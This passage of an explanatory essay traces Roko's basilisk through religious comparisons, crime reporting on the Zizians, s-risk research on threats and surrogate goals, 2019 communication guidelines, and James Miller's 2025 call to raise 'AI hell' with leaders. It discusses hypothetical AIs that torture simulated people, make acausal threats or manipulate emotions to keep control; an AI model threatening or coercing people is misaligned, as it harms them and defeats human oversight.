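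The comparison with religion probably works differently, because it gives listeners a reason to doubt the speaker. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a paper posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that implicit religious narratives may have led the philosopher Toby Ord to rate the danger of AI too highly compared with climate change. *There's a Basilisk in the Bathwater* (2024), an article in the journal *Religions*, suggests that attention to extreme outcomes, good or bad, may obscure larger facts about the technology. Such suspicions are a good reason to check an estimate, but they can't show that it is wrong. Listeners who have already rejected hell may nevertheless feel that the comparison settles the question. The comparison is least relevant to scenarios in which suffering is a by-product of a system indifferent to it, because these don't involve a judge or sinners.

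Some people took the popular version seriously. In June 2018 a Twitter user wrote that if every child born from now on would suffer unspeakably at the hands of an AI "in a Roko's basilisk way", they would choose not to have children. The tweet left out Roko's donors, his decision theory and his rule about knowledge. The user took the phrase to mean an AI that makes enormous numbers of people suffer, which is much closer to a suffering risk than Roko's argument was.

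## The Zizians and the basilisk as a label for a community

In 2025 Roko's basilisk began to appear in crime reporting about the Zizians, a small group on the fringe of the rationalist community that investigators have linked to six deaths in California, Pennsylvania and Vermont. ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes them as young, highly intelligent computer scientists who seem to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI.

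The Zizians are named after Ziz LaSota, a computer engineering graduate from Alaska. Authorities call her the group's leader, a label she rejects, and her lawyers deny that she and her friends formed a cult. LaSota moved to the San Francisco area hoping to join the rationalists and the effective altruists, who use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. She attended workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches rationalist methods, and lived on boats with a group of friends. She came to believe that the two halves of a person's brain can have different genders and moral characters.

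LaSota later fell out with CFAR and MIRI, which she and her friends accused of discriminating against trans women, misusing donors' money and ignoring animal welfare. CFAR stopped inviting her after staff raised concerns about her. In November 2019 police arrested her and three others at a protest outside a CFAR retreat. A rationalist then published an anonymous warning that called the group a cult and coined the name "Zizians".

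### The deaths and the charges

The first death followed a dispute over rent. Curtis Lind, a landlord in Vallejo, California, had let members of the group live on his land and later sued them for unpaid rent. By his account, several people stabbed him there in November 2022. He shot two of them and killed one, Emma Borhanian. On 31 December, somebody shot Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of LaSota's associate Michelle Zajko, in their home in Pennsylvania.

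Lind was stabbed to death on 17 January 2025, before he could testify about the first attack. Three days later, US Border Patrol agents stopped a car in Vermont. Agent David Maland and Ophelia Bauckholt, one of the two people in the car, died in the shooting that followed.

| Defendant | Accusation | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two people accused of attacking Lind in 2022 | Murder of Borhanian, because their attack led Lind to shoot her | Trial due in January 2027 |
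| A data scientist, 22 when arrested | Murder of Lind, allegedly to stop him testifying | Prosecution continuing |
| Michelle Zajko | Murder of her parents; supplying the gun used to kill Maland | Denies killing her parents |
| Teresa Youngblut, the driver in Vermont | Murder of Maland | Pleaded not guilty; could face the death penalty |
| Ziz LaSota | Possessing guns as a fugitive; trespassing, gun and drug offences; obstructing an investigation | Pleaded not guilty to the federal gun charge |

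LaSota is not charged with any of the killings. In March 2026 her lawyer asked the court to assess whether she was fit to stand trial, and the judge agreed to the request. Fenton (2026) reported on 12 November, in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, that she would represent herself against the gun charge.

The Vermont case has moved slowly. *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (Keays, 2026) reports that a hearing on 28 September was the first for more than a year. The judge was worried about how slowly the government was sharing its evidence with the defence, and set another hearing for 23 November. *‘Substantial concerns’* (Keays, 2026) quotes a filing in which Youngblut's lawyers question whether the officers' accounts of the shooting are accurate.

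Prosecutors charged Zajko in June 2026, three and a half years after her parents died. Barmann (2026) writes in *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged With Murdering* that there is still no "smoking gun". The district attorney said that if Zajko did not fire the shots, she was aligned with whoever did. Zajko has suggested in court filings that her father killed her mother and then himself.

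Leatham, one of the two defendants in the Borhanian case in California, also faces charges over an attempted escape, according to Briefly's *'Zizian' suspect to face charges in escape attempt from Solano County jail*.

Two of the six dead were the group's own associates, and Lind said he had shot one of them in self-defence. Headlines about "six deaths" can easily suggest that the group murdered all six. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a letter from jail in which Zajko wrote that she and her friends "aren't a murder cult and haven't murdered 6 people". Even if prosecutors prove every charge, her claim that they haven't murdered six people will be true in the ordinary sense of murder.

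### LaSota's blog and Roko's argument

The most detailed attempt to connect these events with rationalist ideas was a July 2025 New York Times article, *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then the Killings Started*. Beam (2025) drew on conversations with dozens of rationalists and described LaSota as having been "a typical budding Rationalist of the era", who followed the debates on LessWrong and devoured Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. He also wrote that rationalists like to talk about Roko's basilisk, and he reported that LaSota had described on her blog a fear that a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her for trying to save the world.

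In both LaSota's fear and the basilisk, an AI that doesn't exist yet threatens someone alive now, and the threat can work only because the victim foresees it. The two AIs have opposite goals, but a reader who meets the ideas together will probably take LaSota's fear for an example of the basilisk.

Roko's AI is benevolent and punishes people on its own side who gave too little to reducing existential risk, so they could escape by giving more. LaSota's AIs are hostile and punish people for opposing them. The effort that would satisfy Roko's AI would get her tortured, and she would have to stop to be safe. Anyone who believed in both threats would expect punishment whatever they did. In the earlier example, LaSota's coalition corresponds to Carol, the rival AI who punishes people for having helped Bob.

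The main objections to Roko's argument also apply to LaSota's version. The torture would come too late to change anything, and she knew no more about the AIs' policy than Roko's readers did. A coalition makes the story even less likely, because several AIs with different goals would all have to agree to spend resources on the punishment.

LaSota's fear nevertheless weakens a common defence of the rationalists, that the whole subject amounts to one bad post from 2010. LaSota took a different punishment scenario seriously, and people around the Singularity Institute had discussed acausal blackmail before Roko wrote anything. Yudkowsky said in 2014 that he had banned the topic partly because he feared some unknown variant of Roko's argument. LaSota's scenario is a variant, though it seems to have troubled her because she found it believable, which did not require any AI to exist.

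Others changed Beam's story as they passed it on. A blog reposted the article four days later under a headline ending "Then She Started Killing", an accusation that prosecutors have not made against LaSota. Al-Sibai summarized the Times account for the technology site Futurism under the headline *AI Safety Advocate Linked to Multiple Murders*, which identified LaSota by her cause. But Al-Sibai also called LaSota's views extremist and reported that other rationalists were alarmed by the rhetoric around her.

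### Did a punishment scenario contribute to the violence?

The strongest claim about the group is that a fixation on apocalyptic scenarios, including the basilisk, drove it to extreme acts. The blog is good evidence that LaSota once feared such a scenario. It doesn't show that Youngblut, Zajko or the people accused of attacking Lind shared the fear, or that LaSota still felt it in 2022, when the deaths began.

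The fear also seems a poor explanation for the violence, since somebody who gave in to it would abandon the attempt to save the world and live quietly. A more promising suggestion is that LaSota defied it. A person who has decided to carry on despite the prospect of endless torture may not be much deterred by prison, and may come to see other people's caution as cowardice. But this is a guess about her state of mind, and she is not accused of carrying out any of the attacks.

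The motives suggested for the killings have nothing to do with future AIs. Prosecutors allege that Lind's killer wanted to prevent him from testifying. The first attack on Lind arose from a dispute over rent. In the Zajko case, the district attorney said the daughter had been estranged from her parents for a year and did not answer a text her mother sent hours before the shooting to try to repair the relationship. Maland died after he pulled over Youngblut and Bauckholt for an immigration inspection.

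Decision theory is a more plausible influence on the Zizians' conduct than the basilisk. They interpreted timeless decision theory as requiring them never to give in to blackmail or other wrongs. This resembles the standard answer to Roko, which is that people who never yield to threats give nobody a reason to threaten them. If the theory did contribute to the Zizians' conduct, they were misapplying that answer and need not have believed in the basilisk at all.

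It would be a bad misapplication. Yudkowsky's advice was to ignore acausal blackmail, and ignoring an imaginary blackmailer has no consequences. Refusing to pay a landlord has immediate ones, and a landlord who asks for rent is not a blackmailer. A policy of refusing threats is also not a reason to attack the person who makes them. In Yudkowsky's own example of two people dividing a sum of money, the response to an unfair demand is just large enough to make the unfairness unprofitable.

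### What reporters and former associates blame

People who knew LaSota mostly talk about isolation and influence. One CFAR employee said LaSota recruited trans women who were clever, often somewhat autistic, and "extremely vulnerable and isolated". The group also practised sleep deprivation meant to let one half of the brain sleep at a time and to strengthen commitment to the cause. In 2018 a member died by suicide, and an anonymous rationalist blamed the practice. LaSota wrote that the member had done the sleep practice incorrectly.

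Some of these accounts come from people on the other side of the feud, so they call for some caution. But there is independent evidence of the separation from friends, since Bauckholt and Youngblut both reportedly cut off theirs before the Vermont shooting. Exhaustion and that kind of separation can make people suggestible whatever ideas they hold.

Al-Sibai quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that some of the odd people the movement attracted were "genuinely crazy and in a contagious way among the susceptible". This explanation is convenient for him because it blames the people and not the ideas. But his writing did matter to at least one of the accused. The man charged with killing Lind dictated a long statement to San Francisco Chronicle reporters, addressed to Yudkowsky, in which he said he had once been Yudkowsky's follower. Yudkowsky refused to read it and told the reporters, "Audience should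 not be a reward for crime."

The Nation (2025) blames the internet more widely. Its reporter describes the Zizians as "tech nerds" who became radicals on Discord message boards and on forums where people share fan fiction that also serves as propaganda. The article also condemns coverage that treated the group's trans members as a reason to fear trans people in general. The basilisk can lead people to make a similar mistake about rationalists, though people choose their ideas and can fairly be asked to defend them.

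Anna Salamon, co-founder and director of CFAR, gave the explanation most uncomfortable for the wider community. She told Beam that the belief that AI will either bring utopia or kill everybody has an all-or-nothing quality, and that this is already part of the way towards the dynamics of a doomsday cult. Salamon had tried to keep LaSota out of a CFAR fellowship, but a committee overruled her. She has some interest in presenting the Zizians as outsiders, but her remark is more credible because it criticises an outlook shared by many people who never joined them.

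Her point applies to fear of extinction alone, without any punishment scenario. People who believe that everyone's fate depends on what they and a few others do over a few years can come to think that ordinary obligations no longer apply to them. Most people who hold such a belief live peacefully, so it can't be a sufficient cause of violence, but it may help a domineering leader justify sacrifices.

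### How the basilisk came to stand for everyone

In September 2026, Albert Burneko used the basilisk to criticise a much more powerful group in his Defector essay *What If We Could Have A Future?* He was responding to two Anthropic engineers who had written on Twitter that AI could kill everyone, one of whom put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Burneko introduced the basilisk as a thought experiment "popular among a certain set", by which he meant hyper-rationalists, futurists and effective altruists. He wrote that such people now command a critical share of the world economy.

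He argued that most alarmed people inside the AI industry don't want to halt their work, but want the public to see AI as inevitable and to discuss how to build it, not whether to. He saw the same trick in the basilisk, which he said persuades people to give up choosing their future and submit to an imagined one. He acknowledged that one of the two engineers had resigned.

This is a serious criticism of people who forecast a catastrophe and go on building the thing they expect to cause it, but it doesn't fit Roko. In Burneko's summary, the AI punishes those who tried to prevent it or refused to help, and the prudent response is to help. Roko concluded that nobody should build such an AI. He was asking the people who hoped to build the machine the question that Burneko thinks the rationalists avoid.

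"Popular" is also ambiguous. The basilisk is well known among rationalists, and Beam may be right that they like to talk about it. But few respondents to the 2016 survey thought Roko's argument was correct, and Bensinger pointed out in 2015 that commenters had rejected it from the start. The survey is ten years old and did not represent all futurists or effective altruists, so it doesn't show what everyone Burneko criticized thinks today. He offered no evidence that any of them accept the argument.

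The label also groups together people with opposite aims. Yudkowsky, who is more closely associated with the basilisk than anyone except Roko, has since written a book with Soares called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Whatever its faults, that position is at odds with accepting AI as inevitable. Burneko's complaint was about alarmists who work in the industry, but a reader who learns the label from him cannot distinguish them from the industry's opponents.

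Members of the community have good reason to object when writers use one rejected post to characterize thousands of people. The case of the Zizians strengthens the objection, since CFAR had excluded LaSota and a rationalist had publicly warned against the group years before most of the deaths. The Wall Street Journal's article mentions the exclusion in its title, *A Silicon Valley Intellectual Society Kicked Them Out*. Its reporter thought that LaSota fitted the movement's archetype at first, but also found that other rationalists had seen her ideas as increasingly violent.

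The critics are also right that rationalists are unusually exposed to ideas that can frighten a vulnerable person, because they encourage one another to follow strange arguments to their conclusions and to take small chances of vast harm seriously. A few readers were badly distressed in 2010, LaSota later feared a threat of the same type, and in May 2025 the San Francisco Chronicle reported a series of psychiatric crises among people preoccupied with AI catastrophe. Such harm doesn't depend on many people believing Roko, so the community has a responsibility towards those who are struggling, even though most members rejected the basilisk.

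The two engineers had made a forecast about extinction that involved no punishment and gave nobody a reason to help build AI to protect themselves. The forecast might be exaggerated, and it might be hypocritical for someone who still works at Anthropic to repeat it, but refuting Roko's argument would not answer it.

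## How suffering-risk researchers presented their subject after 2017

By 2017 many people knew the idea of an AI that tortures people only as a joke, which made suffering risks an awkward subject to introduce. Max Daniel tried that year at a conference for effective altruists in Boston. He represented the Foundational Research Institute, a small group founded in 2013 that is now called the Center on Long-Term Risk.

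### A talk that opened with *Black Mirror*

Daniel began with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*, naming the source only after he had told it. A man called Matt has the job of persuading copies of human minds to work as virtual butlers. When one of them, Greta, refuses, he speeds up time for her so that she endures many months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Daniel said it was "virtually certain" that this would not happen, because no future that people imagine now is likely to come about in exactly that form. But he thought many plausible futures were like it in relevant ways, or worse, and he went on to define s-risks.

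In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks*, the text of the talk, Daniel compares risks by how many individuals they affect and how bad they are for each one. A fatal car crash is terrible for the victim but affects few people. Lifelong torture is arguably worse, but it may also have only one victim. S-risks are extreme on both measures. He acknowledges that Greta's story is not an s-risk, but says it would be one if it happened to enough minds.

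Daniel's scene resembles the basilisk quite closely, since Matt makes Greta, a simulated person, suffer so that she will obey him. But Matt wants to change what Greta does next, whereas Roko's AI would punish decisions already made, and hearing about Greta puts nobody in the audience at risk. Daniel did not mention Roko or draw the comparison. He used the story to show that severe suffering does not require cruelty, because Matt only wants an obedient butler.

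He thought evil intent accounted for a tiny part of the danger. The first sentient machines might have no way of communicating, and their makers could cause them to suffer without noticing. A powerful AI with a pointless goal, such as making paperclips, might run simulations that contain sentient beings to learn something from them. Agents competing for the same resources might also cause suffering by harming each other, even if all of them would rather avoid it.

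Daniel told listeners that the one thing to remember about the probability of s-risks was "This is not Pascal's wager!" He said Pascal relied on one arbitrarily chosen set of ancient books, whereas worries about s-risks rest on scientific theories and general knowledge of the world. He also rejected the argument that people should work on s-risks simply because they are the worst risks, since it leaves out how probable they are, whether anyone can reduce them, and how many people are already trying.

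These are good answers to the reasoning that made the basilisk frightening. However, Daniel did not estimate a probability himself. He argued that s-risks were not much less likely than human extinction caused by AI, and that anyone who worried only about extinction had the burden of proof.

### How LessWrong's users received it

Kaj Sotala, a longtime LessWrong user, posted a link to the talk. A user named cousin_it replied that it was clearly the most important thing he had read there in a long time. He reasoned that an s-risk could be over a million times worse than extinction without being a million times less probable, so people should focus on s-risks.

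Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed. He guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less probable than extinction, and that the available ways to reduce them were perhaps 10 times less effective. On those figures, an s-risk would have to be about 1,000 times as bad as extinction for work on it to do as much good as work on extinction. Christiano doubted that it could be anywhere near a million times as bad once people allowed for uncertainty about their own values. Another user thought cousin_it's argument sounded like a recipe for "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger gets money from a victim by describing stakes so enormous that even a tiny chance of them seems decisive. Cousin_it answered that one-in-a-million events were not that rare. This reasoning was very close to the kind Daniel had warned against.

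The temptation came partly from the subject itself. Lukas Gloor, who worked with Daniel, later wrote that researchers had started from how bad such outcomes would be and then looked for ways they might happen. He admitted that people who deliberately search for reasons to expect something tend to find them.

The *Black Mirror* story put off at least one reader, who had scrolled "a very long way" before finding out what an s-risk was and had by then lost interest, "mainly because generalizing from fiction is not useful". Brian Tomasik, who had written about future suffering for years, pointed out that the first sentence after the title described s-risks as risks of severe suffering in the far future. Daniel still thanked the reader and added a paragraph at the top with the definition.

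The complaint about fiction is only partly fair, since Daniel did not claim that the episode was evidence about the future. But later in the talk he explained that people judge an event's probability by how easily they can recall an example, and argued that they therefore underestimate events without precedent. By the same reasoning, a memorable scene of torture could make people overestimate a particular kind of s-risk, even if they are told the scene won't happen.

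The story may also have helped. Cousin_it had seen similar articles before, but this was the first that "shook" him. A 2016 article from the same institute had much the same content and had already appeared on LessWrong without this effect. Gloor said he and his colleagues had deliberately written it in a balanced way and avoided strong claims. Another user credited the talk's title, which contained the catchy term "s-risks", and complained that earlier writers had used off-putting words such as "computronium" (matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible). Neither user mentioned Greta, so the comparison shows only that the bolder presentation did better with some readers.

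The harshest mockery was aimed at a comparison with factory farming, not at the idea of torture by machines. To make s-risks seem more familiar, Daniel had said they were "roughly as severe as factory farming" but with a larger scope. A user called Lumifer quoted only the first half of this and called it "a direct ticket to the loony bin". Tomasik explained that "severe" meant how bad things were for each individual, but this did not persuade Lumifer, who saw factory farming as an efficient way of producing food. Another user noted that Daniel had assumed an audience sympathetic to veganism. He had been speaking to one, at a conference where, he said, the food was largely vegan, but on LessWrong the comparison seemed stranger than anything else in the talk.

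### Did the ban cost LessWrong a research subject?

A user called komponisto was puzzled by the excitement because he had thought that s-risks were conventional wisdom on LessWrong, which had even had "an infamous scandal" about one class of them. Sotala replied that people had reacted to "That One Scandal" either with "Let's Never Talk About This Again" or by repeatedly bringing it up to complain about how moderators had handled it. He had never seen anyone conclude that this was an important kind of risk that deserved separate investigation. Neither used the word "basilisk", although the ban had ended nearly two years earlier.

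Sotala's description of the reaction matches the record. But readers could also take his remark to mean that LessWrong missed the chance to found a field, which is harder to show.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who had contributed to LessWrong's work on decision theory, answered that users had discussed such risks in 2012 and sporadically since then. He recommended searching the site for "hell simulations" and asked cousin_it whether he hadn't realized this himself in 2012. Cousin_it said he had missed an important step, that pain might be much easier to produce than the things people value. The ban on Roko's argument therefore did not stop LessWrong's users from discussing vast future suffering, but they did not turn their discussions into a research programme.

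Wei Dai also gave a reason for this unrelated to the ban. He had always thought that preventing astronomical suffering would eventually require a Friendly AI, so the work would not differ much from existing work to prevent extinction. Now that more people were involved, he thought it might make sense to separate the two. Komponisto similarly argued that research on decision theory already covered s-risks. Another user objected that decision theory deals only with how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another, so it makes no difference to the theory whether the worst outcome is poverty, death or extreme suffering.

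The field also began elsewhere while the ban was still in force. One user pointed out that Tomasik had outlined many of the field's main concerns in 2011, in a post about dystopian futures on the utilitarian forum Felicifia, and that the Foundational Research Institute followed in 2013. Their interest in suffering was ethical and did not depend on the scandal.

The ban probably did discourage work on one narrower topic, how to make threats unprofitable. Christiano wrote in 2017 that the best way he could think of to reduce s-risks was to make civilization less vulnerable to extortion. He argued that almost all s-risks arise because some civilizations hate suffering, which gives others a reason to create it or threaten to. People could have reached this idea from Roko's post in 2010 if they had been free to discuss it, but Yudkowsky would have regarded that discussion as the hazard, and nobody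 can say how far it would have got.

### Threats as a bargaining problem

When the institute's researchers began to write about threats, they used a very different style from both Roko and *Black Mirror*. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018) calls threats an important form of "agential" s-risk, meaning one that an agent brings about on purpose. It proposes giving an AI an extra, "meaningless" goal. If a blackmailer is drawn into threatening that goal and carries out the threat, nothing anyone really cares about is lost.

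Three articles on Tobias Baumann's website about s-risks analyse how threats work. Baumann worked closely with the institute. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000.

Bob does better to pay if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that Alice will press the button. If she always carries out her threats, she profits on average only when more than a third of her victims pay, since each payment brings her $1,000 and each refusal costs her $500. Once Bob has refused, pressing the button costs her money and gains her nothing.

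Roko's AI would be in Alice's position toward someone who had not donated, and the LessWrong wiki's version of his argument also uses the names Alice and Bob. But here Alice and Bob are alive at the same time and Bob has received the threat, so he does not have to predict the behaviour of something that doesn't exist yet. The worst that can happen to him is poverty, so readers can learn why threats succeed or fail without imagining themselves or anyone else in pain.

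*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* lists three conditions that extortion must meet to work well, one of which is that the threatener can gain much more than it can lose. *Research priorities for preventing threats* leaves open whether threats are the most likely cause of very bad futures or whether serious threats are too unlikely to matter much. Its other questions include how much of the danger comes from humans and how much from AI, and which decision theories would make an AI more likely to issue or receive threats.

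By the end of 2019 the institute's parent organisation, the Effective Altruism Foundation, was more confident. Its plans for 2020 quoted a research agenda's claim that strategic threats "against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering". The agenda's precedent was the Cold War, and its topics included credible commitments and peaceful bargaining. Its section on the foundations of rational agency also included "acausal reasoning", the least conventional part of Roko's argument.

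Baumann left threats out of his 2017 introduction for newcomers, a list of frequently asked questions. His main example was an AI that simulates people to study human psychology or predict what they would do in a conflict, and his others were suffering computer programs and the spread of wild animals to other planets. He answered the objection that this was far-fetched by saying that s-risks could come about in many unrelated ways, so some s-risk might be fairly likely even if each scenario was not. If there were ten independent ways, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one would be almost 10%. The basilisk, by contrast, requires all of its dozen or so assumptions to be true. If twelve independent assumptions each had an even chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about 1 in 4,000. Baumann's argument is weaker if his scenarios share an assumption, and several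 do require artificial minds to be capable of suffering.

The institute also revised its definition of s-risks around the end of 2019. The old definition compared future suffering with all the suffering on Earth so far, while the new one covers events that cause a significant amount of suffering compared with what is otherwise expected in the future. The institute's researchers had heard that the old definition put people off because it could include a galaxy-wide utopia whose inhabitants sometimes had headaches, and seemed to imply that somebody ought to prevent that future. They also worried that if the term covered unimportant cases, people would think s-risks in general were unimportant. The misunderstandings they were responding to had no connection with Roko.

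DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists threats among several possible causes of s-risks. S-risks may be by-products of other aims, occur naturally, or be deliberate. Deliberate ones could come from sadistic rulers, a wish for retribution, a small training error that makes an AI pursue the opposite of what its designers wanted, or conflict between AIs. AIs that fail to reach a compromise may cause harm as a tactic, although none of them wants it for its own sake. All of them would be better off avoiding such conflict, so DiGiovanni compares it to war between rational states and recommends research on cooperation.

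His discussion of retribution comes closest to a punishment scenario. Many people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence requires, and a dictator with advanced technology might act on that belief for a very long time. This explanation is simpler than Roko's and has many historical precedents.

### The communication guidelines of 2019

The most explicit advice on how to discuss the subject is in *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, an internal Effective Altruism Foundation document by Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019). They mainly want to prevent violence. They worry about people who believe the future will contain more bad than good, act on their own calculations whatever others think, and take ideas seriously enough to do unusual things. Such a person might decide that causing human extinction would be a kindness. Anna Salamon later expressed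 a similar concern about all-or-nothing beliefs among people who fear AI.

They ask writers to consider how their "least sophisticated reader" might understand a text, and how people might distort it as they pass it on. Writers should usually discuss practical ways of reducing s-risks without dwelling on how bad the future could be. They should use graphic descriptions of suffering only where essential, and add context, since such descriptions can lead to rash decisions and "a distorted view of how likely specific bad outcomes are". Daniel gave some context for Greta's story by saying that it wouldn't happen. But most of his talk was about how the future could go wrong, so it would have been hard to give under these rules.

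Vollmer and colleagues also suggest sharing risky material privately among researchers instead of posting it online, which they say had already worked well for raising awareness of s-risks. This draws much less attention than Yudkowsky's method, because outsiders don't see a deletion. It also has drawbacks, and the guidelines are a small example. They opened with a request that readers get permission before sharing them further. The Effective Altruism Foundation published them at the end of 2019, after community members had asked for transparency, and listed among its mistakes that it had not published them sooner or sought feedback more systematically.

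Nick Beckstead, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote matching advice for people who focus on preventing extinction, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019). He asks them not to imply that the future will be close to ideal if humanity survives. He recommends discussing ways to prevent astronomical harms, but only with receptive audiences, such as people "especially open to unusual ideas". MIRI, Yudkowsky's own institute, was among the organisations that endorsed this advice.

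Money and cooperation also help explain the restrained tone. Open Philanthropy gave the Effective Altruism Foundation a $1 million grant in 2019, and the foundation expected the guidelines to make major funders more interested in s-risks. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected an uneven bargain, in which people worried about suffering had to soften their arguments while the other side only had to mention dangers it should care about anyway. Vollmer and colleagues tell writers to choose honesty if it conflicts with cooperation, but advice to say less about how bad the future could be still affects what the public hears, even if nobody says anything false.

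### Stated and inferred lessons

Neither set of guidelines mentions the basilisk. Baumann and Magnus Vinding, who co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, have made no well-known statement drawing a lesson from it either, though both have written so much that a passing remark may exist. Daniel did discuss ridicule in 2017, but his example was *The Terminator*. He recalled that ten years earlier almost everyone had mocked or misrepresented worries about superintelligent AI, and that Bill Gates had since endorsed a book on the subject. He concluded that a strange cause could win support if it had solid arguments. This one success is encouraging, but it gives little indication of how many other strange causes failed.

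Some of the researchers' habits would make sense as reactions to the basilisk, so this section compares those habits with the reasons the researchers gave.

| Practice | Stated reason | Possible lesson from the basilisk |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting graphic descriptions of suffering | They cause rash decisions and distort judgements of probability | Roko's post badly distressed a few readers |
| Expecting others to distort an argument | Someone might conclude that extinction is desirable | Journalists reversed Roko's conclusion |
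| Sharing risky drafts privately | It keeps most of the benefits with fewer dangers | A public deletion attracts attention |
| Explaining threats with money | It gives a simple example | Readers cannot mistake themselves for the victims |
| Writing mainly for effective altruists | They neglect the subject and are likely to work on it | The general public might laugh |

The last column is inference. The scandal may have influenced the researchers, who had lived through it or could easily have read about it. But each practice can be adequately explained without the scandal, and economists were using small sums of money to explain threats long before LessWrong existed.

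Researchers also continued to use sensational openings. The publisher's description of Baumann's 2022 book *Avoiding the Worst* begins with *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Black Mirror* and the question of what would happen if "worst-case scenarios could actually become reality". It then describes the book's focus as risks that are "both realistic and avoidable", moving from fiction to sober argument as Daniel had five years earlier. Baumann said he aimed the book mainly at effective altruists concerned with the long-term future because they somewhat neglected the subject and had no single introduction to it. Anyone who had concluded from the basilisk that stories about tortured minds invite ridicule would probably have chosen another opening.

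### Weirdness points

Peter Hurford makes the most developed argument about ridicule, which is that people who defend too many odd ideas at once use up their "weirdness points" and lose their listeners. LessWrong's wiki editors saw the basilisk as an example, because it combines AI safety, acausal trade and other ideas that are odd alone and odder together. On this view, the basilisk damages the ideas it combines, since someone who laughs at acausal blackmail may also dismiss the ordinary worry that an AI will have the wrong goals.

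Daniel likewise asked his audience to accept that computers might suffer, that people might settle space, that superintelligent AI was plausible, and that the life of a battery chicken was worse than not existing. Lumifer found the remark about farming absurd and then dismissed Daniel, which fits Hurford's prediction. A campaigner for veganism can leave out anarchism, but Daniel would have had difficulty separating his ideas because the case for worrying about cosmic suffering depends on most of them.

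Ozy Frantz argues for looking strange from the start. If a writer publishes conventional opinions for years and then makes a passionate case for the importance of insect suffering, Frantz expects the audience to hope for a return to the usual political complaints. The example of cousin_it gives Frantz's view some support, since a forum known for odd beliefs was a good place to find someone who would take Daniel seriously.

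Katja Grace described a more complicated tradeoff. The wiki's editors concluded from this that communities with different aims and members should differ in how normal they try to look and whose idea of normal they follow. They suggested that the basilisk might drive away conventional computer scientists but attract people who like unorthodox ideas. Beckstead's advice to save discussion of astronomical harms for receptive audiences follows the same principle. This works best when a writer can choose the audience. Daniel could do that in Boston but not on LessWrong, where people who had never been to an effective altruism conference read his remark about chickens.

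## Recent arguments for using or openly discussing punishment scenarios

In late 2025, two writers rejected this restraint in forum posts. James Miller wanted to frighten powerful people with the prospect of lasting torment. Kat Woods wanted researchers to discuss threats of torture openly because she thought keeping quiet about them protected nobody.

Miller is an economist at Smith College who has written about game theory and superintelligence for many years. He published *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* on LessWrong on 29 October 2025 under the user name James_Miller. His CV lists earlier posts from the same account.

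### Miller's case for frightening leaders

Miller argues that warnings of extinction have failed. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei have all given such warnings while running companies that build AI, and he saw no sign that anyone was slowing down. He thinks leaders have heard similar threats about nuclear war and climate change for so long that they no longer react. He also thinks voters can't do much, because company heads don't answer to them and AI develops faster than governments change. People already ask AI leaders for their "P(doom)", the probability they give to an AI catastrophe, and Miller wants them to ask for "P(suffering)" as well.

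He expects pain to hold people's attention where death does not. He writes that fear of hell made medieval nobles pay for cathedrals and monasteries and go on crusades, and that people still read Dante's *Inferno*. His modern example is Roko's basilisk, which became notorious despite its "fringe premises". He takes its notoriety as proof that suffering inflicted by machines fascinates people in a way that extinction doesn't.

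He also argues that suffering changes what leaders stand to gain. Being able to kill more people has usually been a military advantage, so a leader may see a technology that could kill everyone as something to get before his rivals do. A machine that keeps humanity in constant pain offers no such advantage. Older leaders may also have a selfish reason to race, if they hope AI will arrive in time to save them from dying of old age.

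Miller gives no figures, but invented ones show how the argument works. Suppose a leader values a greatly extended life at 100 and an ordinary death at 0. If racing gives him a 50% chance of the long life and caution gives him 10%, racing is worth 50 and caution is worth 10. Now add a 1% chance that racing leads to a torment he values at −10,000. Racing is then worth −50, and caution is better. If the chance of torment is only 0.1%, racing is worth 40 and he should still race. With these numbers, caution is better only when the chance of torment is above 0.4%. The argument therefore depends on how likely the torment is, and Miller says only that it is less likely than extinction.

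Miller's proposals for regulation depend less on fear. Regulators who worry about extinction have to argue about uncertain forecasts, but Miller thinks they could act at once against a system that makes threats, simulates pain or manipulates people's emotions to keep control. These are sensible warning signs, and regulators could look for them without believing anything about hell. But they would miss some dangerous systems this way. Miller himself compares AI to factory farming to show that an indifferent system can cause terrible suffering, and such a system need never threaten anybody.

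### The objections on LessWrong

The post did badly on the forum, with −2 points and nine comments in LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*. Dawn Drescher's *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* (2023) has 95 points in the same index, so readers were not simply objecting to the word "hell".

One commenter doubted Miller's premise that warnings were failing because "you and all your children and grandchildren might die" didn't sound bad enough. He added that suffering risks are "even more speculative" than extinction, so focusing on them would be harder to justify. He also thought that comparisons with hell would lead people to dismiss the warnings as religious apocalypse dressed up in scientific language.

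Miller evidently wrote the reply, since it mentions "the students at my college". He argued that the audience had to include the Trump administration, so a connection with religion might help. He complained that powerful people seem to tune out when they hear about extinction. Miller wrote that when Altman told the Senate that AI might kill everyone, people thought he meant job losses, and that concern about AI's water use was getting more attention than extinction.

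The other side replied that many people treat climate change as an extinction risk, and that this has won sympathy for movements such as Extinction Rebellion. They also argued that water use gets attention because it is measurable and happening now, and because people were already worried about shortages. Miller agreed that the point about climate change held for some people, but said that Republicans, who controlled the US government, detest Extinction Rebellion.

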